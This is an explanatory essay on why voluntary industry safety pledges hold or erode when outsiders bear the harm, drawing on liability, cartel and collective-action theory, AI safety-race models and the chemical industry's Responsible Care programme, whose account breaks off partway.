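# When industries police themselves and outsiders bear the risk: why voluntary pledges hold or erode

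## What industry self-regulation is, and what changes when outsiders bear the harm

Industry self-regulation is the practice of firms in an industry setting and applying rules for their own conduct without a law that requires it. Chemical makers, advertisers, toy makers and, more recently, developers of artificial intelligence have all done this. The rules usually rest on a pledge, a public promise that no law compels a firm to make. Definitions vary. *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities* (Lenox, 2003) counts one firm's restraint as self-regulation if it provides a public good beyond legal requirements, but reserves "industry self-regulation" for firms that act together to improve the standing of their whole trade. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, uses a broader definition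 in *Industry Self-Regulation* (2015) and includes some schemes that governments require firms to join.

*Self-Regulation* (Ogus, 1997) classifies these arrangements by how independent the rule-makers are of government and how much legal force the rules carry. In the loosest form of self-regulation, a single firm makes a promise about its own conduct, as McDonald's did when it replaced its styrofoam "clamshell" boxes with paper packaging, an example from Resources' *How Well Do Voluntary Environmental Programs Really Work*. A trade association, a non-profit body of competitors in one industry, can write a code for all its members. But Nash, in *Industry Codes of Practice*, found in a 1999 survey that only about seven of the thousands of national trade associations in the United States had codes of environmental management. Associations depend on members' dues, and a firm that dislikes a code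 can quit and still benefit from the association's lobbying.

Firms can also make their pledge to a government, as leading AI companies did at the White House in July 2023. Breaking such a pledge is not in itself an offence, but the officials who received it can respond with a law. A code backed by a regulator is stronger. The National Advertising Division, the American advertising industry's watchdog, refers advertisers that ignore its recommendations to the Federal Trade Commission, which can investigate them. In some countries a financial firm must join an industry scheme to get its operating licence, so the scheme is mostly compulsory, though the industry still drafts the rules.

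### Customers can leave, neighbours cannot

Suppose a factory makes resin for furniture companies, and on some days its fumes drift over a nearby town. A filter would stop the fumes, but the furniture companies get the same resin either way, and the factory's owners save money by not installing one. The residents neither make nor buy the resin, so they are third parties, or outsiders, and economists call the harm to them an externality.

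Customers are better placed than outsiders to put pressure on an industry, because they can shop elsewhere. When Australian supermarkets brought in bar-code scanners, shoppers worried that the till would charge more than the shelf label, and the supermarkets adopted a code that gave customers a wrongly priced item free. Professions also have a reason to regulate themselves. Bad accountants damage the reputation of all accountants, so the professional bodies set minimum qualifications and review members' work. Both examples come from Tasman Asia Pacific's *Analysis of market circumstances*, a consultancy's report for the Australian government on where self-regulation works well or badly. The report argues that the incentive to self-regulate depends on the size of the external cost and the share of it that falls on the firms under the code. According to the report, firms have little incentive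 where other people bear most of the cost, unless those people can apply pressure through the courts or a boycott.

The town's residents can do little with a boycott because, as Nash points out, chemical, oil and wood-pulp firms sell mainly to other firms. Ogus thinks self-regulation may suit cases where the people who create a risk can negotiate easily with the people exposed to it, and gives workplace safety as the familiar example. Bargaining is more difficult for several thousand residents who may not know what is in the air.

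Yet codes tend to appear in industries where outsiders bear the harm. Nash compares chemicals with medicines. A 1998 study estimated that drug side effects killed more than 100,000 people a year in the United States, but drug makers kept the better public image and had no plans for a code. One reason may be that people choose to take medicines but rarely choose to breathe a chemical plant's by-products. Chemical, oil and forestry companies wrote their codes after learning from accidents and opinion polls how badly the public thought of them. Outsiders' anger can therefore produce a code, but whether the code reduces the harm depends on how much of that harm the firms also suffer.

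### How the harm can return to the firm

Liability is the most direct route, since the residents sue and the firm pays. It weakens once the harm exceeds what the firm owns. Shavell (1986) showed this in a simple model in *The Judgment Proof Problem*. Let *x* be the cost of the care a firm takes, *p(x)* the chance of an accident, which falls as *x* rises, and *L* the loss if one happens. The efficient level of care minimises *x + p(x)L*. But a firm whose assets *y* are smaller than *L* can lose only *y*. Under strict liability, where a firm must pay for any accident it causes, such a firm, if risk-neutral, minimises *x + p(x)y* instead and takes too little care, or none if *y* is small enough.

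The gap can be large. In a hypothetical case, an explosion would do $1 billion of damage, and a safety system costing $1 million a year would cut the yearly chance of one from 1% to 0.5%. The system would prevent $5 million a year in expected damage. But a company with $50 million in assets can lose only that much, so it would save just $250,000 a year and would not buy the system. The decision can also depend on the legal rule. Under a negligence rule, a firm that took due care owes nothing, so the system eliminates its expected liability instead of halving it. A company with $150 million in assets would therefore buy the system under negligence, where it saves $1.5 million a year, but not under strict liability, where it saves $750,000. The $50 million company would refuse under either rule.

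Residents must also prove who harmed them, which is hard when illness develops slowly or several plants operate in the same valley. A code can even weaken their case because, as Lenox notes, a member can cite its adherence to industry practice as evidence of due diligence. Liability also keeps others from learning from accidents. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insurance for AI systems, describes how this happens in cyber insurance, where firms hide the findings of their own investigations for fear of creating evidence of negligence.

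An insurer that must pay for the damage has reason to insist on precautions, but a firm that could not pay for the damage in full has little reason to buy insurance. In Shavell's example, someone with $30,000 who buys $100,000 of cover spends 70% of the premium on losses that victims would otherwise have borne. And if insurers cannot observe how much care a firm takes, such as how well a nuclear utility trains its operators, insurance weakens the firm's incentive to be careful.

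This route failed badly in West, Texas, where ammonium nitrate detonated at the West Fertilizer Company on 17 April 2013. The explosion killed 12 emergency responders and three members of the public, and hospitals treated more than 260 injured people. Insurance Journal (2016) reported that the nearest school, about 550 feet away, suffered catastrophic damage; it was not in session. Insurance-related losses were an estimated $230 million. The company had $1 million of cover, according to Business Insurance (2016), and filed for bankruptcy.

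One insurer did what insurers are supposed to do in theory. It surveyed the plant, made recommendations, and cancelled the policy when the company did not follow them. The company found another insurer, and the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates chemical accidents, saw little evidence that the new insurer ever inspected the site. Texas did not require it to. The Board asked the state's insurance department to issue guidance for insurers of such plants, on matters including the plants' distance from homes and schools. The department declined, and the Board closed the recommendation as an unacceptable response in its *Recommendation Status Change Summary* (2021). Insurance for AI companies may have a similar gap when it comes to catastrophes. Brokers generally expect existing policies to cover most or all of the AI perils seen so far, according to *When Does Regulation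 by Insurance Work?* (2025), but that expectation does not extend to catastrophes.

A threatened law gives an industry a political reason to limit harm that falls on outsiders. Adopting a voluntary code to head off a stricter law is pre-emption by pledge. The Australian Treasury's *Approaches to promoting and coordinating industry self-regulation* reports that a taskforce named this motive, along with higher sales, among the reasons industries regulate themselves. The threat has to stay believable, though, and lobbying weakens it. Ogus cites research on advertising and commodity exchanges in which self-regulators became aggressive only when they saw that public agencies were about to intervene. He adds that self-regulators may doubt the threat because intervention is costly.

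In 2010 the US Federal Communications Commission proposed a rule against "bill shock", meaning unexpectedly large phone bills. After the wireless industry revised its code, the commission put the rule on hold but kept the threat of regulation in place by reserving the right to act if companies did not comply. But phone customers are numerous and they vote, so they have more influence with a legislature than one town does, and far more than people in another country, who have almost none.

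Outsiders can seldom tell a careful firm from a careless one, so they blame the whole industry for an accident. After the gas leak at Bhopal in India in 1984, investors marked down the shares of other chemical companies as well as those of the plant's owner. Such spillover losses give rivals a reason both to police one another and to look as if they do. Andrew King, a professor at Dartmouth's business school, found with Michael Barnett that these losses became much smaller after the chemical industry adopted its code. King's other research found that the code had not led members to improve their performance. Tuck School of Business' *Self-Regulation vs. Risky Business* reports both findings, and King calls the combination worrying. Something other than the code may have calmed investors. If the code did, it reduced the industry's losses from accidents without making people who live near the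 plants much safer.

Pressure from staff and investors can either encourage or discourage restraint. A bad reputation makes good employees harder to hire and keep, and accidents lower share prices. But investors also bear the cost of restraint. Lenox expects them to remove managers who sacrifice profit for the public good, or lower-cost rivals to drive such managers out of business, except at closely held private firms whose owners accept lower returns. Staff who object can resign, but the firm then continues without them. Rost (2026) observes in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* that when OpenAI dissolved a safety team in 2024 and senior researchers left, no outside body had the job of asking why.

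### Why members cheat, and how pledges erode

Heading off a law or protecting a shared reputation benefits the whole industry, so each firm has a reason to let the others do the work. Free riding means benefiting from others' restraint without sharing the burden. For example, a firm that never joined a code still gains if the code staves off a law. Adverse selection means that poor performers join a code to hide among better ones. Moral hazard means that members reduce their effort once the code shields them from scrutiny. Lenox reports a comparison of four trade-association programmes, covering more than 4,000 American firms, in which dirtier firms tended to join at least one programme and cleaner firms another. The programmes that avoided adverse selection had a history of expelling members that did not comply. Four programmes are too few to prove that expulsion made the difference, and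 Lenox offers this explanation as speculation.

Erosion is the weakening of a pledge after firms have made it. It takes four forms, and they leave different traces.

Non-compliance means that a pledge's text stays in place but firms' conduct falls short of it. Detecting this requires measuring conduct, preferably by someone other than the firms. In 2013, a year after payday lenders adopted industry standards, the British government surveyed their customers and concluded that the lenders were not fully complying. Checks on paperwork catch less. According to Nash, verifiers of the American chemical industry's code checked whether a company had a documented plan for a transport accident, but not whether the plan was any good.

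Dilution is a change to the text, so anyone can detect it by comparing the old and new versions. Rost reports that outside observers did this in May 2025, when the AI company Anthropic revised its policy on which dangerous capabilities call for which safeguards, and that they judged several commitments weaker. A code that was weak from the start has not eroded, but that doesn't make outsiders any better off.

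Associations can obscure exit, although it should be the easiest form to see, since checking it takes only a membership list. The American association of chemical distributors ended the membership of nine companies that refused an on-site audit, but would not name them. The chemical manufacturers' association maintained that it had expelled nobody, but some firms reportedly resigned under pressure to improve.

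Reinterpretation is the hardest to detect, because the wording and the membership stay the same while firms read the wording more loosely. Under the chemical manufacturers' code, companies were to take measures "appropriate to the risk level," and each company judged what was appropriate. To detect a looser reading, an observer would need to know how a company applied the clause to similar cases in earlier years, which companies seldom have to publish.

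### The case for self-regulation and the case against

Supporters of self-regulation usually argue first that an industry can amend a code faster than a government can amend a regulation, which matters most where technology changes quickly. Bowen (2019) summarises a second argument, based on expertise, that rules cost society less when the people with the best information write them. Codes can also apply across borders. As King puts it, "Firms can regulate where nations cannot". Governments spend less on inspectors, and the OECD adds that codes can cover conduct that legislators are not allowed to regulate, such as some advertising in countries with strong protection of free expression. A code can also become the basis for a law. American toy makers wrote a safety standard in 1976, and a later version of it became mandatory in the United States in 2012.

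People have distrusted self-regulation for just as long. Critics in Ogus's survey object that a self-regulating body writes the rules, interprets them and punishes breaches without answering to voters, and that it can use those powers to keep newcomers out. Some lawyers find the danger of abuse intolerable where the rules affect third parties. The OECD warns that founders may have to weaken a code to win the industry's support. It also describes an American scheme, begun in 1985, that let people opt out of telemarketing calls but bound only members of the Direct Marketing Association. The people called had often bought nothing from the callers. The government eventually judged the scheme ineffective and wrote a binding rule with civil penalties.

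The evidence for the favourable view is weak. The OECD's 23 case studies of consumer schemes left out areas where self-regulation had not been effective, and most had no independent evaluation. The schemes also mainly affect customers, who can complain and switch. On pollution, where outsiders bear more of the harm, the OECD's *Voluntary Approaches for Environmental Policy* finds the environmental effectiveness of voluntary schemes "often questionable" and their economic efficiency "generally low". Rost judges that AI companies' voluntary commitments fail four of six tests of legitimate authority, including accountability, though he acknowledges that these ratings are one analyst's judgement.

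The two camps agree more on what would make a code work. King, who wants self-regulation to succeed, lists credible sanctions, open information, third-party verification, and outsiders who know enough to reward good programmes and punish bad ones. Sanctions are difficult to impose. Lenox notes that competition law (antitrust law in the US) bars firms from jointly boycotting a rival or raising its costs, and that even fines for members may draw a regulator's suspicion. That leaves expulsion as the main penalty, and a firm that expects to be expelled can resign first.

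## When rivals can keep a costly promise: cartel and collective-action theory

An industry that regulates itself is much like a cartel, a group of competitors who agree to keep prices high. Each member gives up sales it could win, and usually no court will punish a member that breaks its word. Much of the theory of promises among rivals comes from research on cartels, which economists have studied for far longer than safety pledges. The rest comes from the study of collective action, where free riding is the central problem.

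### Group size and secret cheating

Olson (1965), in *The Logic of Collective Action*, begins with an industry of many small firms. They all want a higher price and would get one if they all produced less. But a firm that cuts its output alone loses the sales and receives only a small share of the industry's extra revenue. For the same reason, Olson thinks such firms would not pay to lobby for a tariff even if all of them were convinced it served their interests.

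Olson argues that in a large group nobody notices one missing contribution, so a firm that stops paying need not fear that others will follow it out. He also notes that no major state in modern history has supported itself through voluntary contributions, even though patriotism is strong and everyone benefits from law and order. In his view, large groups need compulsion or some other special device, though small ones may provide for themselves.

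Pamela Oliver, a sociologist at the University of Wisconsin, objects that this belief conflicts with research on real groups. Larger groups have more resources and more people who might contribute. Both views may be right, but about different industries. If three or four big firms suffer most of the damage when an industry's reputation declines, they may pay for a code themselves and let small firms benefit without contributing.

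Stigler (1964), in *A Theory of Oligopoly*, shifted attention from the number of rivals to what they know about each other's prices. He assumes that the few sellers in an oligopoly want to collude, and that any agreement a member could profitably break needs enforcement. The danger to a cartel is secret price-cutting, so its strength depends on how easily rivals detect the cuts. A price cut is hard to hide because the seller has to tell customers, who may tell others. If a rival has a 1% chance of hearing about any one cut, its chance of hearing about at least one of 100 is 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%. With 1,000 cuts, it is almost certain to hear of one. Stigler therefore expects collusion to work better against many small buyers than against a few large ones, and especially well against governments that open sealed bids in public.

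Firms that cannot see each other's prices have to infer cheating from lost customers, but they also lose customers through bad luck. Carlton and Peltzman's *Introduction to Stigler's Theory of Oligopoly* describes a seller whose sales have dipped. If it accuses a rival too early, it may start a costly price war when no one has cheated, so it waits until its average sales over many weeks are lower than bad luck would explain. The more its weekly sales normally vary, the longer it has to wait.

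A firm can also take more sales undetected when it has more rivals. In one of Stigler's worked cases, 100 buyers return to their usual seller 95% of the time, and a firm can take extra sales worth about 4% of average sales from each rival before that rival suspects anything. The total is about 17% with four rivals and about 38% with nine.

Much of this makes safety pledges look hard to enforce. A firm that skips a safety test, or switches off a filter at night, has no reason to tell its customers, and only a few employees may know. Its rivals won't learn much from its sales, which could have risen for many other reasons. Stigler adds that a cartel with slow or patchy detection must keep its price close to the competitive level, so that members have little to gain by cheating. An industry that cannot check its members has a similar reason to write a code that requires little of them.

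### A repeated game with numbers

A small model combines these points. An industry has *n* firms. Each period, say a year, a firm that keeps the pledge pays *c* for safeguards. Its compliance brings the industry a total return of *R*, perhaps by improving the industry's reputation or calming a legislature, and all the firms share *R* equally. A firm that cheats saves *c* and gains *g* in sales. The others catch it with probability *p* each period. Once they do, the pact ends for good and every firm earns zero, defined as what it would have earned without any pact.

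If everyone complies, each firm collects *n* shares of *R/n* and pays *c*, so it earns *R − c* per period. A cheat forgoes only its share of the return on its own compliance, so it earns *R − R/n + g*. How the two compare over time depends on the discount factor *δ*, a number between 0 and 1 for how much a firm values the next period against this one. A cheat's profits also stop when the others catch it. The pledge holds if

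*(R − c)/(1 − δ) ≥ (R − R/n + g)/(1 − δ(1 − p))*

Some algebra gives the same condition in a form that is easier to read:

*pδ/(1 − δ) ≥ (c − R/n + g)/(R − c)*

The right-hand side is a firm's gain from cheating for one period, divided by the pact's value to the firm per period. The left-hand side rises with the chance of detection and with the firm's patience.

Take five firms with *c* = 3, *R* = 5 and *g* = 2. A firm acting alone would never comply, since it would pay 3 and get back 1. Within the pact it earns 2 a year, and it can gain 4 more by cheating for a year. If detection is certain, the pledge holds when *δ* is at least 0.67. If *δ* is 0.9, the others must have at least a 22% chance of catching a cheat each year. Changing the assumptions one at a time gives the following thresholds.

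| Case | Lowest *δ* if detection is certain | Lowest *p* if *δ* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Five firms, *R* = 5, *g* = 2 | 0.67 | 0.22 |
| Fifty firms | 0.71 | 0.27 |
| Ten firms, with *g* rising to 4.5 because there are more rivals to take sales from | 0.78 | 0.39 |
| Five firms, *R* = 6 | 0.56 | 0.14 |
| Five firms, *R* = 4 | 0.81 | 0.47 |

Olson's effect is weak in this game. Going from five firms to fifty shrinks each firm's share of its own contribution almost to nothing, but the required detection rate rises by only five percentage points. This is because a bigger industry also has more firms contributing, so each member still earns 2 a year from the pact. Stigler's effect is stronger, because a cheat with more rivals has more sales to take. The return *R* has the largest effect. Cutting it from 5 to 4 halves the pact's value to each member and more than doubles the required detection rate.

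The game also shows why a vague code may outlast a strict one. With *δ* = 0.9 and a detection rate of only 0.1, a pledge that costs 3 fails, but one that costs 1.8 holds, provided the public gives the industry the same credit for both. If the public could tell the difference, *R* would fall too, and the weaker code might do no better than the strict one.

This assumes that the firms expect to keep competing. Suppose they are patient, with *δ* = 0.95, but their race has a 40% chance of ending each year, because one of them wins outright or a new technology makes the contest irrelevant. A dollar of next year's pact profit is then worth 0.95 × 0.6 = 0.57 today. That is below the required 0.67, so the pledge fails even if the others catch every cheat. For the pledge to hold, the yearly chance of the race ending could be at most about 30%. The calculation also leaves out any prize for whoever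 is ahead at the end, which would add to the gain from cheating.

### What the harm to outsiders changes

Now suppose each firm's compliance spares outsiders harm worth 100 a year. The five firms together spend 15 and prevent 500 of harm, so the pledge benefits society far more than it costs. Yet the thresholds in the table stay the same, and the firms would make the same choices if the figure were 1 or 10,000. Harm to outsiders affects those choices only through *R*, as whatever part of it comes back to the firms in lawsuits, threatened laws or lost reputation.

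A small part would be enough. In the race that has a 40% chance of ending each year, if cheating were always detected, the pledge would hold if *R* rose from 5 to about 5.9, a difference of less than 1% of the harm. A penalty on the cheat alone would do more, because the cheat could not share it with its four rivals. While the others comply, any penalty above 4 for each year of cheating would make cheating unprofitable, even if nobody threatened to end the pact.

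If too little of the harm falls on the firms themselves and *R* is below *c*, they lose money by complying even when they all comply, and patience and monitoring cannot help. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) make the related point in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* that competition that harms the public is a collective-action problem for the producers only if the outcome is bad for them too. If they are content with the outcome, they have no problem to solve by cooperating.

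A price cartel never has this difficulty, because restraint makes its members money immediately through higher prices. Members of a safety pledge pay first and then wait for a return that depends on what legislators and the public think of them. Rivals can also agree to do less to protect outsiders, as carmakers have done over pollution, and such a pact is easier to keep because it saves its members money from the first day.

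Retaliation also harms different people in the two cases. A cartel can punish a cheat with a price war, which Askell and colleagues describe as mostly good for consumers. If the members of a safety pledge retaliate by dropping their own safeguards, they harm outsiders, so the threat protects outsiders only if it deters cheating. In the example, one firm's cheating costs outsiders 100 a year, and retaliation by the other four raises that to 500, while each firm loses only the 2 a year that the pact was worth to it.

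That makes false alarms dangerous. Suppose that each year the firms have a chance *f* of wrongly concluding that an honest member has cheated, and that they end the pact if they do. With *δ* = 0.9, the probability of catching a real cheat must then be at least 0.22 + 3*f* for the pact to hold, or 0.52 if false alarms come once in ten years on average. Firms could react more cautiously, and Askell and colleagues note that some forgiveness stops one misreading from setting off a spiral of distrust. But a firm that expects forgiveness also has less to fear from being caught cheating.

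### How many members will stay

The threat to end the pact is also hard to believe. If one of the five firms cheats and the other four carry on, each of the four receives 4 from the shared return and pays 3. Even if the cheat takes all its extra sales from them, they are still half a unit a year better off than with no pact. They would rather put up with the cheat than end the pact, and a firm that foresees this can leave.

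Economists call a coalition stable if no member gains by leaving and no non-member gains by joining. D'Aspremont and colleagues (1983) applied this test to price cartels, and Barrett (1994) applied it to environmental treaties between countries. In the simplest model, each of *n* firms chooses an amount of restraint. Every unit is worth 1 to each firm in the industry, no matter who supplies it. Supplying *q* units costs a firm *q*²/2, so each extra unit costs more than the one before.

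A firm outside the pact adds restraint until the next unit would cost it 1, so it supplies one unit. The members of a pact of size *m* count the benefit to all *m* of them, so each supplies *m* units. Total restraint is then *m*² from the members and *n − m* from everyone else. A member earns that total minus *m*²/2, and a non-member earns it minus 1/2. A member that leaves becomes a non-member facing a pact of *m* − 1 firms, so it stays only if

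*m² + n − m − m²/2 ≥ (m − 1)² + n − (m − 1) − 1/2*

This simplifies to *(m − 1)(m − 3) ≤ 0*, so no pact of more than three firms satisfies it, however large the industry. Lowering the cost of restraint or raising its value does not raise this limit, because either change increases the gains from leaving and from staying in the same proportion.

In an industry of ten firms, a pact of all ten would produce 100 units of restraint and earn each firm 50. But a firm that left would earn 81.5, because it would save most of its costs while the other nine each cut their restraint only from ten units to nine. The stable pact of three produces 16 units in total, compared with 10 without a pact. Its members earn 11.5 each, and the seven outsiders earn 15.5 each.

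The number three depends on these particular benefits and costs, and on the assumption that firms are identical and respond to a departure only by doing slightly less. Barrett found that large coalitions are possible under other assumptions, but mainly when cooperation adds little. Real firms also differ in what they have at stake. Lenox cites evidence from the chemical industry that a critical number of firms can keep a collective effort going even though each would gain by free riding. A firm may also stay because the effort would collapse without it, as can happen with pledges made to avert a law.

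### Shared resources and victims who are not members

Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist, studied communities that had long managed shared fisheries, pastures and irrigation systems themselves. In *Governing the Commons* (1990) she listed eight conditions that the lasting arrangements tended to meet:

- The resource and the group of people allowed to use it have clear boundaries.
- The rules suit local conditions, and what people may take is in proportion to what they put in.
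- Most of the people who live under the rules can take part in changing them.
- The monitors are users themselves or answer to the users.
- Penalties start small and grow with repeated or serious offences.
- Members have quick and cheap ways to settle disputes.
- Governments respect the group's right to organise.
- Large systems consist of smaller groups nested inside bigger ones.

These conditions work because those who break the rules, those who keep watch and those who suffer all belong to one group. A fisher who takes too many lobsters leaves fewer for the neighbours, so they have good reason to keep watch. Lenox repeats Ostrom's example of New England lobster communities, where someone who overfishes may find the buoys cut from their traps. Lenox adds that companies have no comparable sanction, because the law forbids them to destroy a rival's property.

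Four of the eight conditions fail outright when the list is applied to resin makers whose fumes drift over a town. Costs and benefits are out of proportion, because the firms save the price of a filter and the residents bear the harm. The residents have no part in changing the rules, the monitors do not answer to them, and the industry's procedure for disputes is for its members. The first condition holds only in a sense that does not help the town, because the boundary includes the firms and leaves out the people who breathe the fumes. Graduated penalties could still work among the firms, though the firms would judge how serious an offence was by how much it harmed them. Only the right to organise and the nesting of groups are unaffected.

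The firms do share one resource, their reputation. Lenox calls it a "reputation commons", and an association that met all of Ostrom's conditions might manage it well. But protecting the industry's reputation does not always make it safer, because a member that hides a leak protects that reputation as effectively as one that prevents a leak, at least until somebody finds out.

### Safety races

In recent years economists and AI researchers have applied these ideas to companies racing to build more capable AI. Askell and colleagues, who all worked at OpenAI when they wrote their paper, treat careful development as a choice between cooperating and defecting. A company that cooperates keeps its spending on safety at an acceptable level and goes on competing in everything else. They find five things that make cooperation more likely:

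- The company trusts its rivals to cooperate too.
- Everyone gains a lot if all cooperate.
- A company loses little if it cooperates and the others do not.
- A company gains little by taking advantage of a rival's restraint.
- Everyone loses a lot if nobody cooperates.

How much a company must trust its rival before cooperating depends on the payoffs. Suppose the company gains 3 if both cooperate, gains 2 if it defects while its rival cooperates, gets 0 if both defect, and loses 2 if it cooperates alone. It should then cooperate only if it thinks the chance that its rival will cooperate is above two-thirds. If something reduced the loss from cooperating alone to 1, that threshold would fall to one-half.

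The paper recommends four strategies. Companies and others can correct false beliefs, such as the belief that rivals' interests conflict more than they do. Rivals can research safety together, and they can open their work to outside scrutiny, preferably in small steps so that nobody gains much by backing out at any step. Governments, funders or the industry can reward careful companies, for example with early access to the newest computing hardware. These proposals make sense given the payoffs, but the paper does not test them. It also assumes that the first company to build a system gains at least a moderate advantage. It acknowledges that latecomers sometimes do better by learning from the leader, in which case companies would have less reason to race.

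In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when two profit-seeking AI companies would slow down without a government making them. In their model, each company can develop at any speed from a standstill to full speed, and can change its speed at any moment. Safety research advances at a fixed fraction *s* of full speed. Whenever the leading company's technology is ahead of safety research, both companies risk a disaster that would end their profits for good. A company's own progress raises its profits at rate *α*, and its rival's progress lowers them at the smaller rate *β*.

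The outcome depends on the effective hazard *λ*, which measures how dangerous it is for the companies to race when safety research has kept up with them. If *λ* is below *(1 − s)(α − β)*, the companies cannot sustain an agreement to advance only as fast as safety research (pacing). If *λ* is above *(1 − s)α*, racing at all times is no longer an equilibrium (a situation in which neither company can gain by changing its own behaviour). Between the two values, pacing and racing are both equilibria, and which one occurs depends on what the companies expect of each other. Even when the hazard is high, the leader may prefer to keep racing if safety research is already far behind.

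With *α* = 2, *β* = 1 and *s* = ½, the two values are 0.5 and 1. At a hazard of 0.9, both companies would be better off if both paced. But in one example, a leader whose rival keeps racing earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit rate if it slows down and 0.3448 if it races on, so it races even though both companies would rather avoid the risk.

Fudenberg and Koh include only the risk to the companies' own profits in these formulas, and note that companies would find it easier to slow down if they took any of society's losses into account. A disaster that hurt millions of people but left both companies in business would add nothing to *λ*. For many values of *λ*, the threat that can sustain pacing is that both companies will race forever if either one breaks away. Economists call this a grim trigger, and carrying it out here would expose everyone else to the disaster as well.

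Secrecy makes pacing harder. An AI company can use a new model internally for months before releasing it, so its rival reacts late. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a company that starts racing in secret builds a lead equal to the delay multiplied by *1 − s*. With *s* = ½, a one-year delay gives it a lead worth half a year of full-speed work. At intermediate hazards, pacing survives only if the delay is short enough, though at high hazards it can survive any delay. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that companies could shorten the delay by letting an outside evaluator, such as METR, which tests AI models, track their internal progress.

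Faster detection does not always help, however. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study companies whose decision to stop is permanent. When news of a stop travels very slowly, neither company expects the other to respond in time, and racing until disaster strikes becomes an equilibrium. When news travels quickly, each company is tempted to wait for proof that its rival has stopped. If each company thinks it likely enough that its rival is a type that never stops, every equilibrium ends in disaster. At intermediate levels of trust, better monitoring can at first destroy the equilibrium in which both stop early, because each company loses little by waiting. That equilibrium returns only once monitoring improves further.

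These models assume that companies calculate well. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) examines how people behave. Participants raced in pairs and chose in every round between safe development, which moved them one step, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. Unsafe choices also raised a player's own chance of a setback after winning or tying, up to 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. The race lasted at least five rounds, then had a 20% chance of ending each round.

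The experiment did not support its main hypothesis. Participants chose unsafe development about equally often whether the maximum risk was 60% or 90%, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. Later exploratory analyses of 338 participants found that rivals' behavior did predict them. In the most detailed regressions, the odds that a participant would choose unsafe development were nearly twice as high in the round after a rival did so. Players who were behind also took more risks than players who were ahead, although the evidence for this was weaker. The participants were individuals playing for small stakes, not companies, and their unsafe choices put no outsiders at risk. Still, the finding about rivals fits the logic of the repeated game, in which one firm's breach leads to others.

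### Why lost compliance is hard to restore

Trust explains part of the difficulty. In the example with a threshold of two-thirds, a breach that lowers a company's confidence that its rival will cooperate from 80% to 50% is enough to end cooperation, even though the payoffs haven't changed. Restoring the old safety budget does not restore that confidence, so one company has to cooperate first and risk losing 2.

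A similar problem appears in evolutionary models, which don't assume careful calculation. Players in these models copy whichever strategies have earned high payoffs. Fernández Domingos and Han built one with four strategies: always safe, always unsafe, and two that start either safe or unsafe and then copy the rival's last move. Two copiers that start safe stay safe, while two that start unsafe stay unsafe, although each would have matched a safe move. In the reference case, the copier that starts unsafe does best when the maximum risk is 60%, and the one that starts safe does best only at 90%. However, the model fitted the experiment best when they added a lot of randomness and made payoffs matter very little, so it is better evidence of what could happen than of why these participants chose as they did.

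*Cutting Corners or Saving Lives?* (Polyak and Zdyrski, 2026) models drug companies, regulators and a watchful public. In the model, high compliance can undermine itself. When more than about 90% of firms comply, inspections find too little to justify their cost, so regulators withdraw. Cheating becomes profitable again, and compliance falls until inspections are worthwhile. If regulators react a year and a half late, the swings are larger, and compliance falls as low as 55% instead of 65%.

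Recovery is slow because firms copy one another, and when almost none comply, there are few complying firms to copy, even once compliance has become more profitable. If compliance has a constant advantage, an industry that starts with one complying firm in 1,000 takes more than twice as long to reach 50% compliance as an industry that starts with one in 20. Polyak and Zdyrski compared an industry that started at 95% compliance with one that started at 5%, raising the subsidy for compliance in steps. The industry that started at 95% reached 90% compliance with a subsidy of 0.325, while the other needed 0.35.

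That gap is small, and the authors measured it after 150 time units, each representing about a year. They also say that the model does not have two stable states, one honest and one corrupt, so an industry that has lost compliance can regain it. They fitted the model to only eight observations of the drug industry, too few to put much weight on its numbers. The result about how long recovery takes is more useful, because the people an industry harms go on suffering until it recovers.

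## The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme

Responsible Care is the chemical industry's code for health, safety and the environment. It began in Canada and spread to dozens of countries, but most of the statistical research concerns the United States, where factories must report their toxic emissions to the government every year. Researchers can use these reports to compare firms that joined with firms that did not. The industry also met many of the conditions that, in theory, help a pledge last, including having a few large firms that would lose a great deal if the industry's shared reputation suffered.

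### From Bhopal to a code

On 3 December 1984, methyl isocyanate, a lethal gas, leaked from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India. *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (Barnett and King, 2008) puts the deaths at between 3,000 and 10,000 and calls the leak the deadliest industrial accident on record. *Policing Pollution* (Gunningham, 1994) reports some 200,000 injuries.

The Responsible Care code predates the Bhopal disaster. Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop (2004), in *Responsible Care*, trace it to a one-page statement of good intentions that the Canadian Chemical Producers' Association wrote in 1979. In the early 1980s Dow's Canadian company surveyed people at different distances from its plants. Those within six kilometres had opinions about Dow itself, but those farther away judged Dow by what they thought of the whole industry, so Dow could not improve its reputation with them by running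 its own plants well. Several members of the association still refused at first to sign the statement, partly because their lawyers feared that a judge would treat it as the standard of care after an accident. Bhopal and a bad opinion poll led the association to make signing a condition of membership in 1984.

American companies had the same problem. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable view of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%, according to polls that King and Lenox cite in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). Gunningham mentions a 1990 poll in which only the tobacco industry did worse. Insurers also stopped distinguishing between firms. One broker complained in 1985 that underwriters were turning away anything associated with chemicals, even operations that posed no danger to the public.

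The Chemical Manufacturers Association, later renamed the American Chemistry Council, adopted Responsible Care in October 1989. All members had to accept the code to stay in the association. In the late 1990s there were about 180 of them, and together they made most of the industry's output.

### What members had to do

The American code had ten guiding principles and six sets of rules, with more than 100 management practices between them. The rules covered relations with neighbours, pollution, plant safety, workers' health, distribution, and the handling of products by suppliers and customers.

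Responsible Care's rules required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but set no limits on emissions, and each firm decided how much to reduce and how. King and Lenox point out that a company could meet this requirement by using less paper in its offices.

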